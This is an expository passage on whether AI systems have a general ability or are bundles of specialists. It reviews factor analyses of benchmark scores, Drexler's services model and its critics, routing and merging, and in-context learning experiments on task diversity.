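*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of unobserved variables that could explain the correlations between tests. *Principal component analysis*, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. If this first component captures 90% of the variance, a single number per model nearly reproduces the whole table of scores. To decide how many components are real, researchers often use *parallel analysis*, which keeps a component only if it captures more variance than the matching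 component from a table of random numbers of the same size.

In an early study of this kind, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and mathematics. Scores on the tests all correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities beneath a general one, but a statistical model with that structure had no sensible solution. A general factor plus one narrower factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

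Some of the tests were nearly interchangeable. A score combining law, business ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with one covering health and medicine. A regulator who counted these as two domains would learn almost nothing new from the second about which models are better.

Several newer studies also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers standard benchmarks, *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analyses a dataset called WILD. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used the method to track how the factor changes as developers release new models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, included four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. The exception is an older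 paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which found three substantial factors and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Epoch AI's figure comes from its analysis, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, of the scores behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number.

| Study | Sample | Method | Variance captured by the first factor |
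|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis | 65.6% |
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis | 33%, then 31% and 17% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 on | Principal components | About half |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD dataset | Principal components | Almost 70% |
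| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, 6 creative domains | Factor analysis | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Principal components | 79.4% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. Principal component analysis includes some of the variance specific to each test, so it tends to give higher figures than factor analysis. Zhu's sample also counts a model several times if it has several reasoning-effort settings.

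The number of factors depends on the choice of tests and on the rule for keeping factors. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that kept eight factors. The *ADELE technical blog*, by the researchers who built the ADeLe capability scales, argues that such results conflict partly because the test collections don't cover enough kinds of ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their own battery had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. They declined to call their factor general intelligence and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

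### The correlation is across models

A model has one score on each benchmark, so all these studies measure how scores correlate across a population of models. A population can show a strong general factor for reasons unrelated to how any one model works.

Suppose that in 2022 one model scores 20 in law and 30 in chess, while another scores 30 in law and 20 in chess. In 2024 one of the two leading models scores 50 in law and 60 in chess, and the other scores 60 in law and 50 in chess. In 2026 one scores 80 in law and 90 in chess, and the other scores 90 in law and 80 in chess. Within each year, the model that is better at law is worse at chess. Across all six models, though, the correlation between law and chess scores is 0.92, because scores in both subjects rose from each pair to the next.

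Epoch AI warns that this effect is present in its own figures. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer and Zhu tried to remove the effect of time. Krakauer fitted a trend line to the scores on each benchmark and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu estimated the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. So even among models of similar age, a model that is ahead on one benchmark is usually ahead on others. Zhu adds that the trend contains real progress, so removing it removes more than noise.

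Model size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, although the gains flattened out in larger models. According to Zhu, when Kearns removed the improvement expected from size alone from the scores in a public ranking of models, the average correlation between tests dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat this analysis on them.

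Training data is an even harder explanation to rule out. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could create correlations between benchmark scores without any shared mechanism. If one developer collects twice as much good text as another, its model may well know more about law, medicine and chess. So finding a general factor doesn't remove the doubt that a model's breadth comes from broad training.

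### A firm that improves all its specialists together

A general factor doesn't rule out a bundle of narrow systems either. Suppose many firms each sell a bundle like system A, with 20 separate specialists, and each firm spreads its budget evenly over them. Suppose also that differences in budget account for 80% of the variation in scores in every domain, and luck, independent across domains, accounts for the rest. Any two domains then correlate at 0.8, and the first principal component captures 81% of the variance. That is close to Zhu's figure for real models, even though no specialist contributes to more than one domain.

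Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer that raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want many abilities.

The history of AI includes both narrow systems and general learners. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of fairly uncurated web text, and then beat specialised programs on many language tasks.

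The second principal component in Epoch AI's analysis was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at multi-step computer tasks and weak at vision and mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It suggests a stronger test would be whether scores in a domain effectively held out of training follow the general dimension, but outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on.

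Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the first component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he read this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the average would be about −0.25 even if the models made no trade-offs, because the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, and removing it forces what is left of each model's scores to add up to nearly zero. He also found that the factor weakened over time, from 92% of the variance to 64%, but the last period includes only four models, which he says are too few to confirm the trend.

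### Profiles that predict other scores

Statistics are more useful for predicting scores than for explaining them. Epoch AI's index already makes simple predictions, using a curve fitted for each benchmark to convert a model's index value into an expected score.

A *profile* describes each model with several numbers instead of one. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch AI's index to four skill axes, partly because a single difficulty scale can't represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

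Zhu tested whether three factor scores predict a model's benchmark results better than one. He hid one of the four work-related benchmarks, summarised each model's results on the other 11 as a single factor score and then as three, and used each summary to predict the hidden scores. He repeated this for the other three work-related benchmarks, recalculating the factors each time without the hidden benchmark so that none of its information could leak into the prediction.

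The three-number profile did better, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The scores were scaled to have a variance of 1, so this is a gain of roughly 4% of the variance. The gain appeared with the linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The profile also helped to predict the other eight benchmarks, so its benefit was not specific to the work-related ones, which had no factor of their own in the factor analysis. When Zhu predicted each work-related benchmark, he left the other three in the data, which makes the task easier than predicting a whole unfamiliar field.

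A regulator could use such predictions to check a domain count. Suppose a system passes 20 listed domains, and models with a similar profile usually score within 6 points of 72 in a held-out domain. If this system scores 40, its developer has probably prepared it unusually well for the list. A score near 72 would be normal for models of its kind, but weak evidence of learning if their training data already covered the domain.

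## Systems built from specialised parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected something closer to system A than to the single machine that writers on advanced AI have often pictured, which could learn to do anything a person can. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, developers build many *services*, programs that each perform a limited task for a client. One service might translate text while another designs aircraft. The client can be another program, so a complex service can call on simpler ones. Over time the services would cover more and more of the work people do, even if each was fairly narrow.

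Drexler's main reason is the division of labour. A corporation can do things that no employee could do alone because its chemists, accountants and engineers learn and use separate bodies of knowledge in parallel. He saw little benefit in merging such work into a single system, which would have to contain the same divisions, where outsiders could not see them.

This analogy is weaker than it looks because every employee of a corporation is a general learner, who can follow an unexpected instruction, talk to people in other departments and retrain when a job changes. A collection of chess programs and loan-scoring programs can do none of this. Corporations therefore show that specialists can achieve a lot together when each also has general ability.

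Drexler also pictures all possible tasks as points on a floor, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile, and a broader service is a bigger tile. A domain count measures whether the tiles cover 20 marked points, but not whether they cover the floor between them.

### A service that builds services

One of Drexler's services develops new services. If a task falls in a gap between tiles, a training process can build one to cover it. He treats this process as a large but slow tile, because it needs data and computing time before it can do the task. He also imagines AI research systems that search for new network designs and training methods when the ordinary process fails. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so he regards the whole set of services as a general AI.

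Suppose system A gains a builder of this kind, and a regulator tests it on marine insurance, which none of its 20 specialists covers. It scores 20. Without any help from the company's staff, the builder then collects 50,000 documents, trains a new specialist for a week and connects it to the router. The system now scores 80. Each of its 21 models is narrow, and the builder only trains models, but the system as a whole is a general learner because it has become competent in a domain that nobody prepared it for.

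System A is an inefficient learner. System C needs only brief instruction for a new domain, so it is far ahead by Chollet's measure. Its skill is also available almost immediately, while A's customer waits a week. That delay may not matter to someone who cares about what a system might eventually be able to do.

Drexler also separates learning from competence, and points out that software developers do so routinely. A company can release a fixed program and keep the training process in its own data centre.

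That makes it hard to say where the system ends. The product is a general learner if the company ships the builder with it, but a bundle that receives updates if the company keeps the builder and sends out an update a week later. The customer gets the marine insurance skill either way, and the domain count is 20 before the update and probably still 20 after it, because marine insurance isn't on the list. If the company's engineers choose the documents and repair failed training runs, part of the new skill also comes from them.

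### The critics and the arrival of language models

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed with part of Drexler's forecast, finding it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. The broad-training doubt therefore applies to whole professions too, since a program might imitate lawyers well enough by learning from court documents, without understanding law as lawyers do.

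But Ngo doubted that many complex tasks split into separate pieces. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it, and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how a service that understood ideas would pass all this to a service that wrote essays. He had no objection to modules as such, but he argued that people would have to specify what each one does and how they connect, and that systems that learned their own internal organisation were already doing better than ones with parts designed by hand.

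Ngo also observed that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services turn out to need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system. It would be more efficient still if that system could pick up new tasks quickly, because nobody would need to keep training new services.

Ngo's last objection is that an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world to make the modules work together on a new task, so it would have the general ability that the modules lack. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too. If so, they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one, which is an empirical question.

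In 2019 Drexler found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. After GPT-4 appeared, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that a single general system would be more complicated to build. He still considers the services model a good description of how people use AI, since developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts. He also expects the best systems to combine several models.

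Ngo's argument about shared faculties has held up better than Drexler's about separate ones, because developers now often build a general model first and then adapt specialists from it. If system A's 20 specialists were adapted from one general model, they are not 20 independent narrow systems.

### How a request reaches a specialist

Drexler describes a router that represents every request and every specialist as a list of numbers, with similar things given similar lists, and sends each request to the closest specialist. If the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, the router can measure closeness by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

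If the law specialist is at (1, 0) and the protein specialist is at (0, 1), a dispute over the patent on an engineered protein might be at (0.6, 0.8). Its closeness is 0.6 to law and 0.8 to protein design, so the router sends it to the protein specialist, which has no knowledge of patents. A request with a closeness of only 0.1 to every specialist lies in a gap, and a system with a builder could start training there.

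Looking up a specialist is easy once a request has been placed correctly, which is the hard part. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest entries among more than ten million in milliseconds on a single processor. The Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to match customers with products, at a scale of billions. Choosing among the 300 or so specialists that would cover O*NET's broad activities would take no noticeable time.

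A *mixture-of-experts network* also sends its input to selected parts, but the name is misleading. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to several small networks from a pool of thousands. This design can make a network 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation per sentence, because most of the network is idle at any moment. During training, the "experts" specialised on their own in odd aspects of grammar and meaning, not in subjects such as law or medicine.

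That system was trained only to translate, so its experts could hardly have specialised by profession. A network trained on 20 domains might split its work differently. But nothing in the design makes an expert correspond to a human field, so a regulator shouldn't treat the number of experts as a number of domains. Sun and colleagues' test avoids this mistake by treating the whole network as one model.

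### A mathematical argument for splitting

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, claim to prove that a router with specialists needs exponentially less data than a single model. If they are right, developers will have a strong reason to build systems like A. The paper is purely theoretical, so its result depends on its assumptions.

They describe each input by *D* numbers and assume there are *K* tasks. The inputs for any one task vary in only *d* ways, where *d* is much smaller than *D*. For example, a photograph may contain a million pixels, but photographs of one face differ mainly in angle, lighting and expression.

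A learner that isn't given this structure must cover the whole *D*-dimensional space with examples. With *N* examples its error shrinks roughly as 1 ÷ *N*^(1/*D*), so it needs about (1/*ε*)^*D* examples to reach an error of *ε*. The routed system gives each specialist *N*/*K* examples of its own task. Liao and colleagues estimate its total error at roughly *K* ÷ *N*^(1/*d*), so it needs about (*K*/*ε*)^*d* examples to reach the same error.

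With 20 tasks, *D* = 10, *d* = 3, a target error of 0.1 and constants ignored, the single model needs 10¹⁰ examples. The routed system needs 200³, or eight million, which is 1,250 times fewer.

The comparison is unfair to the single model. Liao and colleagues assume that all real inputs lie in the small regions, but they require the single model to cover the entire space. Suppose one store like Chollet's, which answers a new input by finding the closest example, held the eight million examples from all 20 tasks. As long as the regions are well apart and reasonably full, the closest example to a legal question will be another legal question, so the single store will make the same errors as 20 separate ones, without a router. In this setting, the routed system's whole advantage came from information about the tasks that the single model was not allowed to use.

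Liao and colleagues also first assume that the tasks have nothing in common. In an appendix they introduce an overlap *γ*, the shared fraction of what the tasks require, and multiply the data ratio's exponent by 1 − *γ*. They conclude that the exponential advantage holds for any overlap less than total. That is true as the target error approaches zero, but it can fail at realistic errors. In the example above with *γ* = 0.5, the ratio becomes 20³ × 0.1^3.5, or about 2.5, so the routed system needs about two and a half times as much data as the single model. Ngo's argument about shared faculties amounts to the claim that *γ* is large.

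Routing also introduces errors. For a router that is itself a neural network, they estimate that the share of misdirected requests grows in proportion to √(*K*/*M*), where *K* is the number of specialists and *M* is the number of examples that trained the router. Each misdirected request incurs about 1 − 1/√*K* of the maximum possible loss. With constants set to 1 and 2,000 routing examples, a system of 20 specialists misdirects 10% of requests and loses 78% of the maximum on each, so the expected loss is about 8% of the maximum. With 200 specialists, it is about 29%.

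They add this cost to the specialists' error and describe a U-shaped curve, with the lowest total at an intermediate number of specialists. The printed formula doesn't produce that curve. Its first term is proportional to *K*, so it rises with *K*, although they label it as falling. The routing cost also rises with *K*, so the total is lowest with one specialist. An intermediate minimum could appear if finer splitting also made the hardest remaining task simpler, but the formula keeps *d* fixed.

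Another argument in the paper, the "Average Trap", concerns the model's parameters. Suppose a model has one adjustable number *θ*, and its loss is ½*θ*² on one task and 2(*θ* − 10)² on another. The best *θ* is 0 for the first task and 10 for the second. The average loss is lowest at *θ* = 8, where the losses are 32 and 8, whereas two specialised models, one for each task, could both reach zero loss. Liao and colleagues conclude that a single model always performs worse than specialists when its tasks have different ideal settings, and that this gap grows with breadth.

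But the two specialists have two adjustable numbers between them. A single model with two numbers would also reach zero if it used a different one for each kind of input. Liao and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that the single model is large enough to fit its training data exactly, and a model that large may have a setting that suits every task. They reply that the penalty remains whenever training on one task pushes the parameters in a direction that harms another. This does happen, but how much it reduces a large network's performance has to be measured.

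Liao and colleagues cite LoRA, a method for adapting a large language model to a particular task with little compute, as evidence that specialists need less data. But LoRA starts with a model already trained on a great deal of general data. Its efficiency supports Drexler's later view that general models make good specialists easier to build, but doesn't show that a developer could do without the general model.

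### Merging specialists into one network

A developer can also combine specialists by *merging*, which turns the parameters of several trained networks into one set. The simplest way is to average them. In the one-number example, averaging specialists at 0 and 10 gives *θ* = 5, where the losses are 12.5 and 50. The average loss of 31 is worse than the 20 achieved by training on both tasks together. If the specialists had been at 0 and 1, the average loss after merging would be only 0.3, because the loss grows with the square of the distance between them. Merging should therefore work better for specialists that started as copies of one model and have not moved far from it.

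Counting each model separately doesn't reliably distinguish a general learner from a bundle of specialists, because the specialists might be merged. A successful merger would turn system A into a single model with a count of 20 without adding any skill or ability to learn. If a rule applied to models one at a time, a developer could also stay under a breadth threshold by keeping the specialists separate, and customers using the single chat window might not notice any difference.

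### Patchwork AGI

So far one company has assembled the parts. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen when many companies release AI agents that can hire one another. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, and suggest that it might first appear as a *patchwork*, a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them an AGI by itself.

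Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a financial report to describe an ability that a group of agents has but no single agent does. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines everything into a summary.

They expect economic incentives to favour this. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialists whenever those are good enough. Common standards for communication between agents make specialists easier to find and combine. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone added a better coordinating program to an existing network.

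A domain count would be a poor way to detect such a patchwork, because it needs a product to test and a patchwork may have no owner who could submit one. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching the network instead, looking for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across many kinds of thinking, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They accept that people might be part of the patchwork, doing narrow jobs that the agents assign to them.

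The hypothesis is about a future network, and the financial report only weakly supports it. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents in a group may be copies of a single base model. If A, B, C and D are copies that differ only in their tools, the report comes from one general model used four times. Each copy lacked only the others' tools, so one copy with all four tools might work just as well. A network of distinct narrow models would be much better evidence.

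Specialists might also emerge without a designer. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, built a mathematical model in which agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or defer. Both do well on average if one goes and the other defers, and badly if both go. Agents that remember their past choices, and can see a noisy signal of each other's, split into leaders and followers once feedback in the group is strong enough. In the model, whoever runs the platform can prevent the split by weakening the signal. The agents start with the same abilities and develop different habits, so the model is relevant to how roles form but provides little evidence about whether the roles would add up to broad competence.

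### Tasks that need several domains at once

Tasks that combine domains, such as the patent dispute, test the joins between specialists.

Suppose a task needs a legal part and a protein-design part, and each specialist gets its own part right 90% of the time. If nothing went wrong between them, they would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If the system actually succeeds 50% of the time, the handoff between the specialists works about 62% of the time (0.50 ÷ 0.81). Liao and colleagues model groups of agents similarly, by multiplying each agent's chance of success given what it received from the others.

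Longer chains make a weak join easier to see. Compare that system with one whose handoffs work 95% of the time:

| Task | Handoffs work 95% of the time | Handoffs work 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | 90% | 90% |
| Two domains, one handoff | 77% | 50% |
| Three domains, two handoffs | 66% | 28% |

The two systems have identical scores in every single domain, and a domain count would treat them alike.

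Tasks that don't split cleanly are even harder. Suppose a company wants a protein that does a certain job and falls outside a competitor's patent. Each change to the design alters which parts of the patent matter, and each legal finding rules out some designs. If the specialists exchange ten messages and each handoff is 95% reliable, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. If each is 62% reliable, all ten succeed less than 1% of the time. Ngo's example of writing his essay is this sort of task.

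Real systems do have trouble where their parts meet. Liao and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who traced failures in multi-agent systems mostly to system design, misalignment between agents and difficulty in checking results. They also cite Agashe and colleagues (2025), who found that language models coordinate badly when they have to work out what a partner knows or intends. Adding agents often made matters worse.

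Liao and colleagues blame poor arrangements of agents for these failures. In their theory, an error grows or shrinks each time one agent passes work to another. If five agents work in a chain and each multiplies the errors it receives by 1.5, the weights on their individual errors add up to about 13. If each halves them, for example by checking the work before using it, the total is about 1.9. The theory offers sensible engineering advice, but it is less convincing as a defence of the general claim, because any system that fails can then count as badly arranged.

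Combined tasks are better at exposing a crude bundle than at identifying a general learner. System B has no handoffs between models, but its training data may have included the combination. Patent law for biotechnology, for example, is an established field with its own textbooks. A developer could also train one specialist for each of the 190 pairs in a list of 20 domains. Longer lists make this harder. With 300 domains there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, so an examiner who drew combinations at random could be fairly sure that nobody had built a specialist for each.

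### Where the general ability is

A developer can add a planner to handle combined tasks, as in the financial report. The planner identifies which domains a task involves, writes a question for each specialist, checks that the answers fit together and queries the specialists again if they don't. With a good enough planner, a bundle could handle the patent dispute and many other tasks.

The planner then needs some knowledge of every domain. Without the information that a protein can infringe a patent, it would have no reason to consult the lawyer, and it must also recognise when the lawyer's answer makes the design pointless. The planner plays the role of Ngo's overseer. In practice the obvious candidate is a general language model, in which case the bundle would already have a broadly trained network at its centre.

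Drexler would reply that coordination needs much less knowledge than the work itself. He points out that managing a chemical plant overlaps only a little with organic chemistry or finance. A planner could therefore know a little about every domain and rely on specialists for detailed knowledge. Whether such a planner counts as general would depend on the pass mark, since it might pass all 20 domains if the mark were low and none if it were high.

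A tester with access to the parts could find out how much the planner contributes. The tester would run a set of combined tasks on the full system, then on the planner alone, and then on the specialists with a simple router in place of the planner. These scores are invented:

| | Full system | Planner alone | Specialists with a simple router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 80 | 72 | 25 |
| Product Y | 80 | 20 | 65 |
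| Product Z | 80 | 30 | 30 |

Product X is close to being a general model with some expert help. A simple router does most of what the planner does in product Y, so the tasks probably didn't depend much on combining domains. The tester should look for harder ones. Product Z fits Tomašev and colleagues' description of a patchwork, because neither the planner nor the specialists could do the work without the other.

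Usually only the developer can take a product apart like this. If the result looks like product X, the tester has one general model, probably trained on text from all 20 domains, and still has to find out whether it could plan work in a field missing from its training data.

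## Experiments on networks with known training tasks

An outsider who tests a commercial model rarely knows everything it trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing tasks and training small networks on them, so they know exactly which tasks are new to each network. They can also vary the number of training tasks while keeping the total amount of training the same, which lets them test the broad-training doubt directly.

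### Learning from examples in the prompt

Most of these experiments are about *in-context learning*. Developers normally teach a network by adjusting its parameters, but a language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a model will probably continue with "pain", although the prompt never mentions French. If system C's developers put their worked examples in the prompt, C learned its eight extra domains this way.

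A correct answer doesn't show what the examples contributed. The model has certainly read plenty of French, so it may have used the examples only to identify which familiar task to do. Or it may have worked out from them how to do something new.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found that the number of training tasks can determine whether a network memorizes those tasks or learns a general way to solve new ones. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they rearranged the pixels in a fixed random way and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labelled 7 in one task. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences of images to predict each image's label from the labelled images before it.

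When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them all, and further examples in a sequence didn't improve its accuracy. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was doing, so its accuracy improved during the sequence, but only on those tasks. The network needed at least 8,192 training tasks before it also improved on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

This ability partly carried over to other kinds of image. After training only on digits, the network saw 99 labelled pictures from a new collection and had to label the hundredth. It was right 62% of the time for clothing and 53% for Japanese characters, but only 19% for small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Guessing would give 10%. A standard training method that adjusted a network's parameters after each of the same 99 examples scored 51% on clothing and 15% on the photographs.

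Kirsch and colleagues also trained networks that saw one image at a time, with no examples to learn from. The number of tasks these networks could handle grew in proportion to their size. They resemble Chollet's hashtable, since each extra task takes up more capacity. Kirsch and colleagues found no such limit for a large enough transformer trained on enough tasks, presumably because a general procedure takes up the same capacity however many tasks it is used for.

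### A stored list or a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose simpler tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They could calculate the best possible predictions for these tasks and compare them with the network's.

Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, called weights. An example consists of eight random inputs and one output, which is the sum of each input times its weight, plus random noise. The prompt contains up to 16 examples from one task, and the network must predict the output for the next set of inputs. This problem is called linear regression. Raventós and colleagues drew *M* lists of weights at random, trained a transformer on only those *M* tasks, and repeated this with different values of *M*, up to about a million.

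They compared each network with two methods. The *stored-list method* is the best possible one for a system that will only face its *M* training tasks. It averages the stored tasks, giving more influence to those that better fit the examples in the prompt. Task *i* counts in proportion to exp(−*E*ᵢ ÷ 2*σ*²), where *E*ᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples and *σ*² is the noise variance, here 0.25. The *general method*, ridge regression, has no list and estimates the weights from the examples, with a slight pull towards zero that fades as examples accumulate.

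A made-up case with a single weight shows how the methods differ. Suppose the training tasks have weights of 0 and 1, every input in the prompt is 1, and the noise happens to be zero. Each method then estimates the weight as follows:

| | Training task (true weight 1), 1 example | Training task, 16 examples | New task (true weight 2), 1 example | New task, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-list method | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
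| General method | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.60 | 1.97 |

On the training task, both methods end up close to the truth, and the stored list is slightly better. On the new task, the stored list settles on the nearest weight it contains, and no number of further examples will change that.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors matched those of the stored-list method. It was as good as possible on its training tasks and far worse than the general method on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards the general method. Raventós and colleagues tested some networks on new tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks:

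| Training tasks | Training sequences per task | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | About 4 million | Same as the stored list, worse than the general method |
| 1,024 | About 125,000 | Better than the stored list, worse than the general method |
| 32,768 | About 3,900 | Same as the general method |

They then gave the networks more training on the same tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks, extra training moved the predictions towards the stored list. With 32,768 or more, it moved them towards the general method. For a smaller network, the switch came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

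The network that used the general method had trained on far fewer tasks than were possible. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of weights per task from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and then 66,000, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. So a network can succeed on tasks that were not in its training data, which is evidence against treating the coverage of system B's training data as the upper limit of what it can do.

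### Familiar tasks hide the difference

Suppose a regulator picks 20 of the training tasks and tests two of these networks on them, one with 32 training tasks and one with 32,768. With a reasonable pass mark and enough examples in the prompt, both would get a count of 20. If the regulator raised the pass mark, the network with the stored list would be more likely to keep its count, since Raventós and colleagues found that networks that learned the general method had slightly higher error on their training tasks. The network that can't learn anything new would then have the higher domain count.

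Improving scores on the training tasks don't distinguish a general learner from a bundle of narrow systems either. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) compares training on 10 tasks with training on 100. Error on the training tasks fell steadily in both cases, but error on new tasks rose with 10 training tasks and fell with 100.

Training on more tasks may not always reduce accuracy on familiar ones. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the total at 1.2 million training prompts and varied the number of tasks from 24 to 192. For a learner whose internal features stay fixed during training, more tasks improved performance on new tasks but reduced accuracy on old ones. For a learner that develops its own features, as transformers do, the main effect was better performance on new tasks.

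### Which tasks, as well as how many

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same source as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when training covers only one region of the possible tasks.

Their tasks have ten weights, scaled so that each task is a point on a ten-dimensional sphere. They chose one point as the pole and trained each network only on tasks within a certain angle of it. An angle of 90° would cover half the sphere and 180° all of it. There was no limit on the number of different training tasks within that cap.

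Networks trained on tasks from caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly on tasks outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well inside and outside. When the examples were noisy, this change occurred at about 135° instead.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere's surface and one of 135° covers more than 99%, so little of the sphere was missing from training when the switch happened. Still, in the noise-free case, the tasks near the opposite pole were at least 55° from any training task, so the networks were not just copying a close neighbour. Networks also had some success outside their caps when the caps were 45° or larger, and a 45° cap covers less than 1% of the sphere.

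Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying the size of the cap and the number of tasks in it. They found three kinds of network. Some did well only on their training tasks, some also handled new tasks within the cap, and some handled new tasks anywhere.

The middle kind is a problem for tests on held-out domains. If system B trained on contract law and criminal law, it might pass a test on the law of trusts and still fail one on marine biology, so a regulator who held out only the law of trusts would overestimate how far B's ability extends. The networks with small caps were also better than a standard general method at learning new tasks inside the cap from very few examples. Quick learning near the training data can therefore come from a narrow specialism, so Chollet's advice to compare only systems with similar starting knowledge applies to these networks too.

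*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) includes a control for this. Its networks train on between 1 and 16 arithmetic tasks, and one of the held-out tasks is finding the number before a given number. Some networks train without the task of finding the number after a given number, and some of those also train without subtraction. To run the same control for law or medicine, someone testing a commercial model would have to retrain it.

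The number of tasks may matter less than these thresholds suggest. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, trained several transformers on 256 regression tasks each. The sets of tasks had the same average and the same spread in every direction, and differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set has compared with a bell curve. All the networks first approached the general method, and those trained on an ordinary random set of tasks were the first to shift to memorising. Reducing the kurtosis delayed this shift, and the network whose tasks had no excess kurtosis kept generalising until training ended.

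Turnbull and Simon went further with a simpler model whose internal features stay fixed. They trained it on only four tasks, each with three weights, spaced evenly around zero. It predicted new tasks almost perfectly and hadn't begun to memorise after a billion training samples, though they expect it eventually would. By contrast, a transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained on 32 random tasks behaved like a stored list of those tasks.

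So counting a system's training tasks has the same weakness as counting the domains it passes. A network can learn more from four well-chosen tasks than from 32 random ones. But Turnbull and Simon could choose their tasks this way because each was a list of numbers, and nobody knows how to calculate the kurtosis of a set of domains such as law, chess and protein design.

### General learning that fades

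Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning could appear during training and then disappear. The networks began relying instead on information stored in their parameters, while their training error kept falling. Raventós and colleagues saw something similar below their threshold, where networks approached the general method and then moved away from it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe the same sequence for intermediate numbers of tasks.

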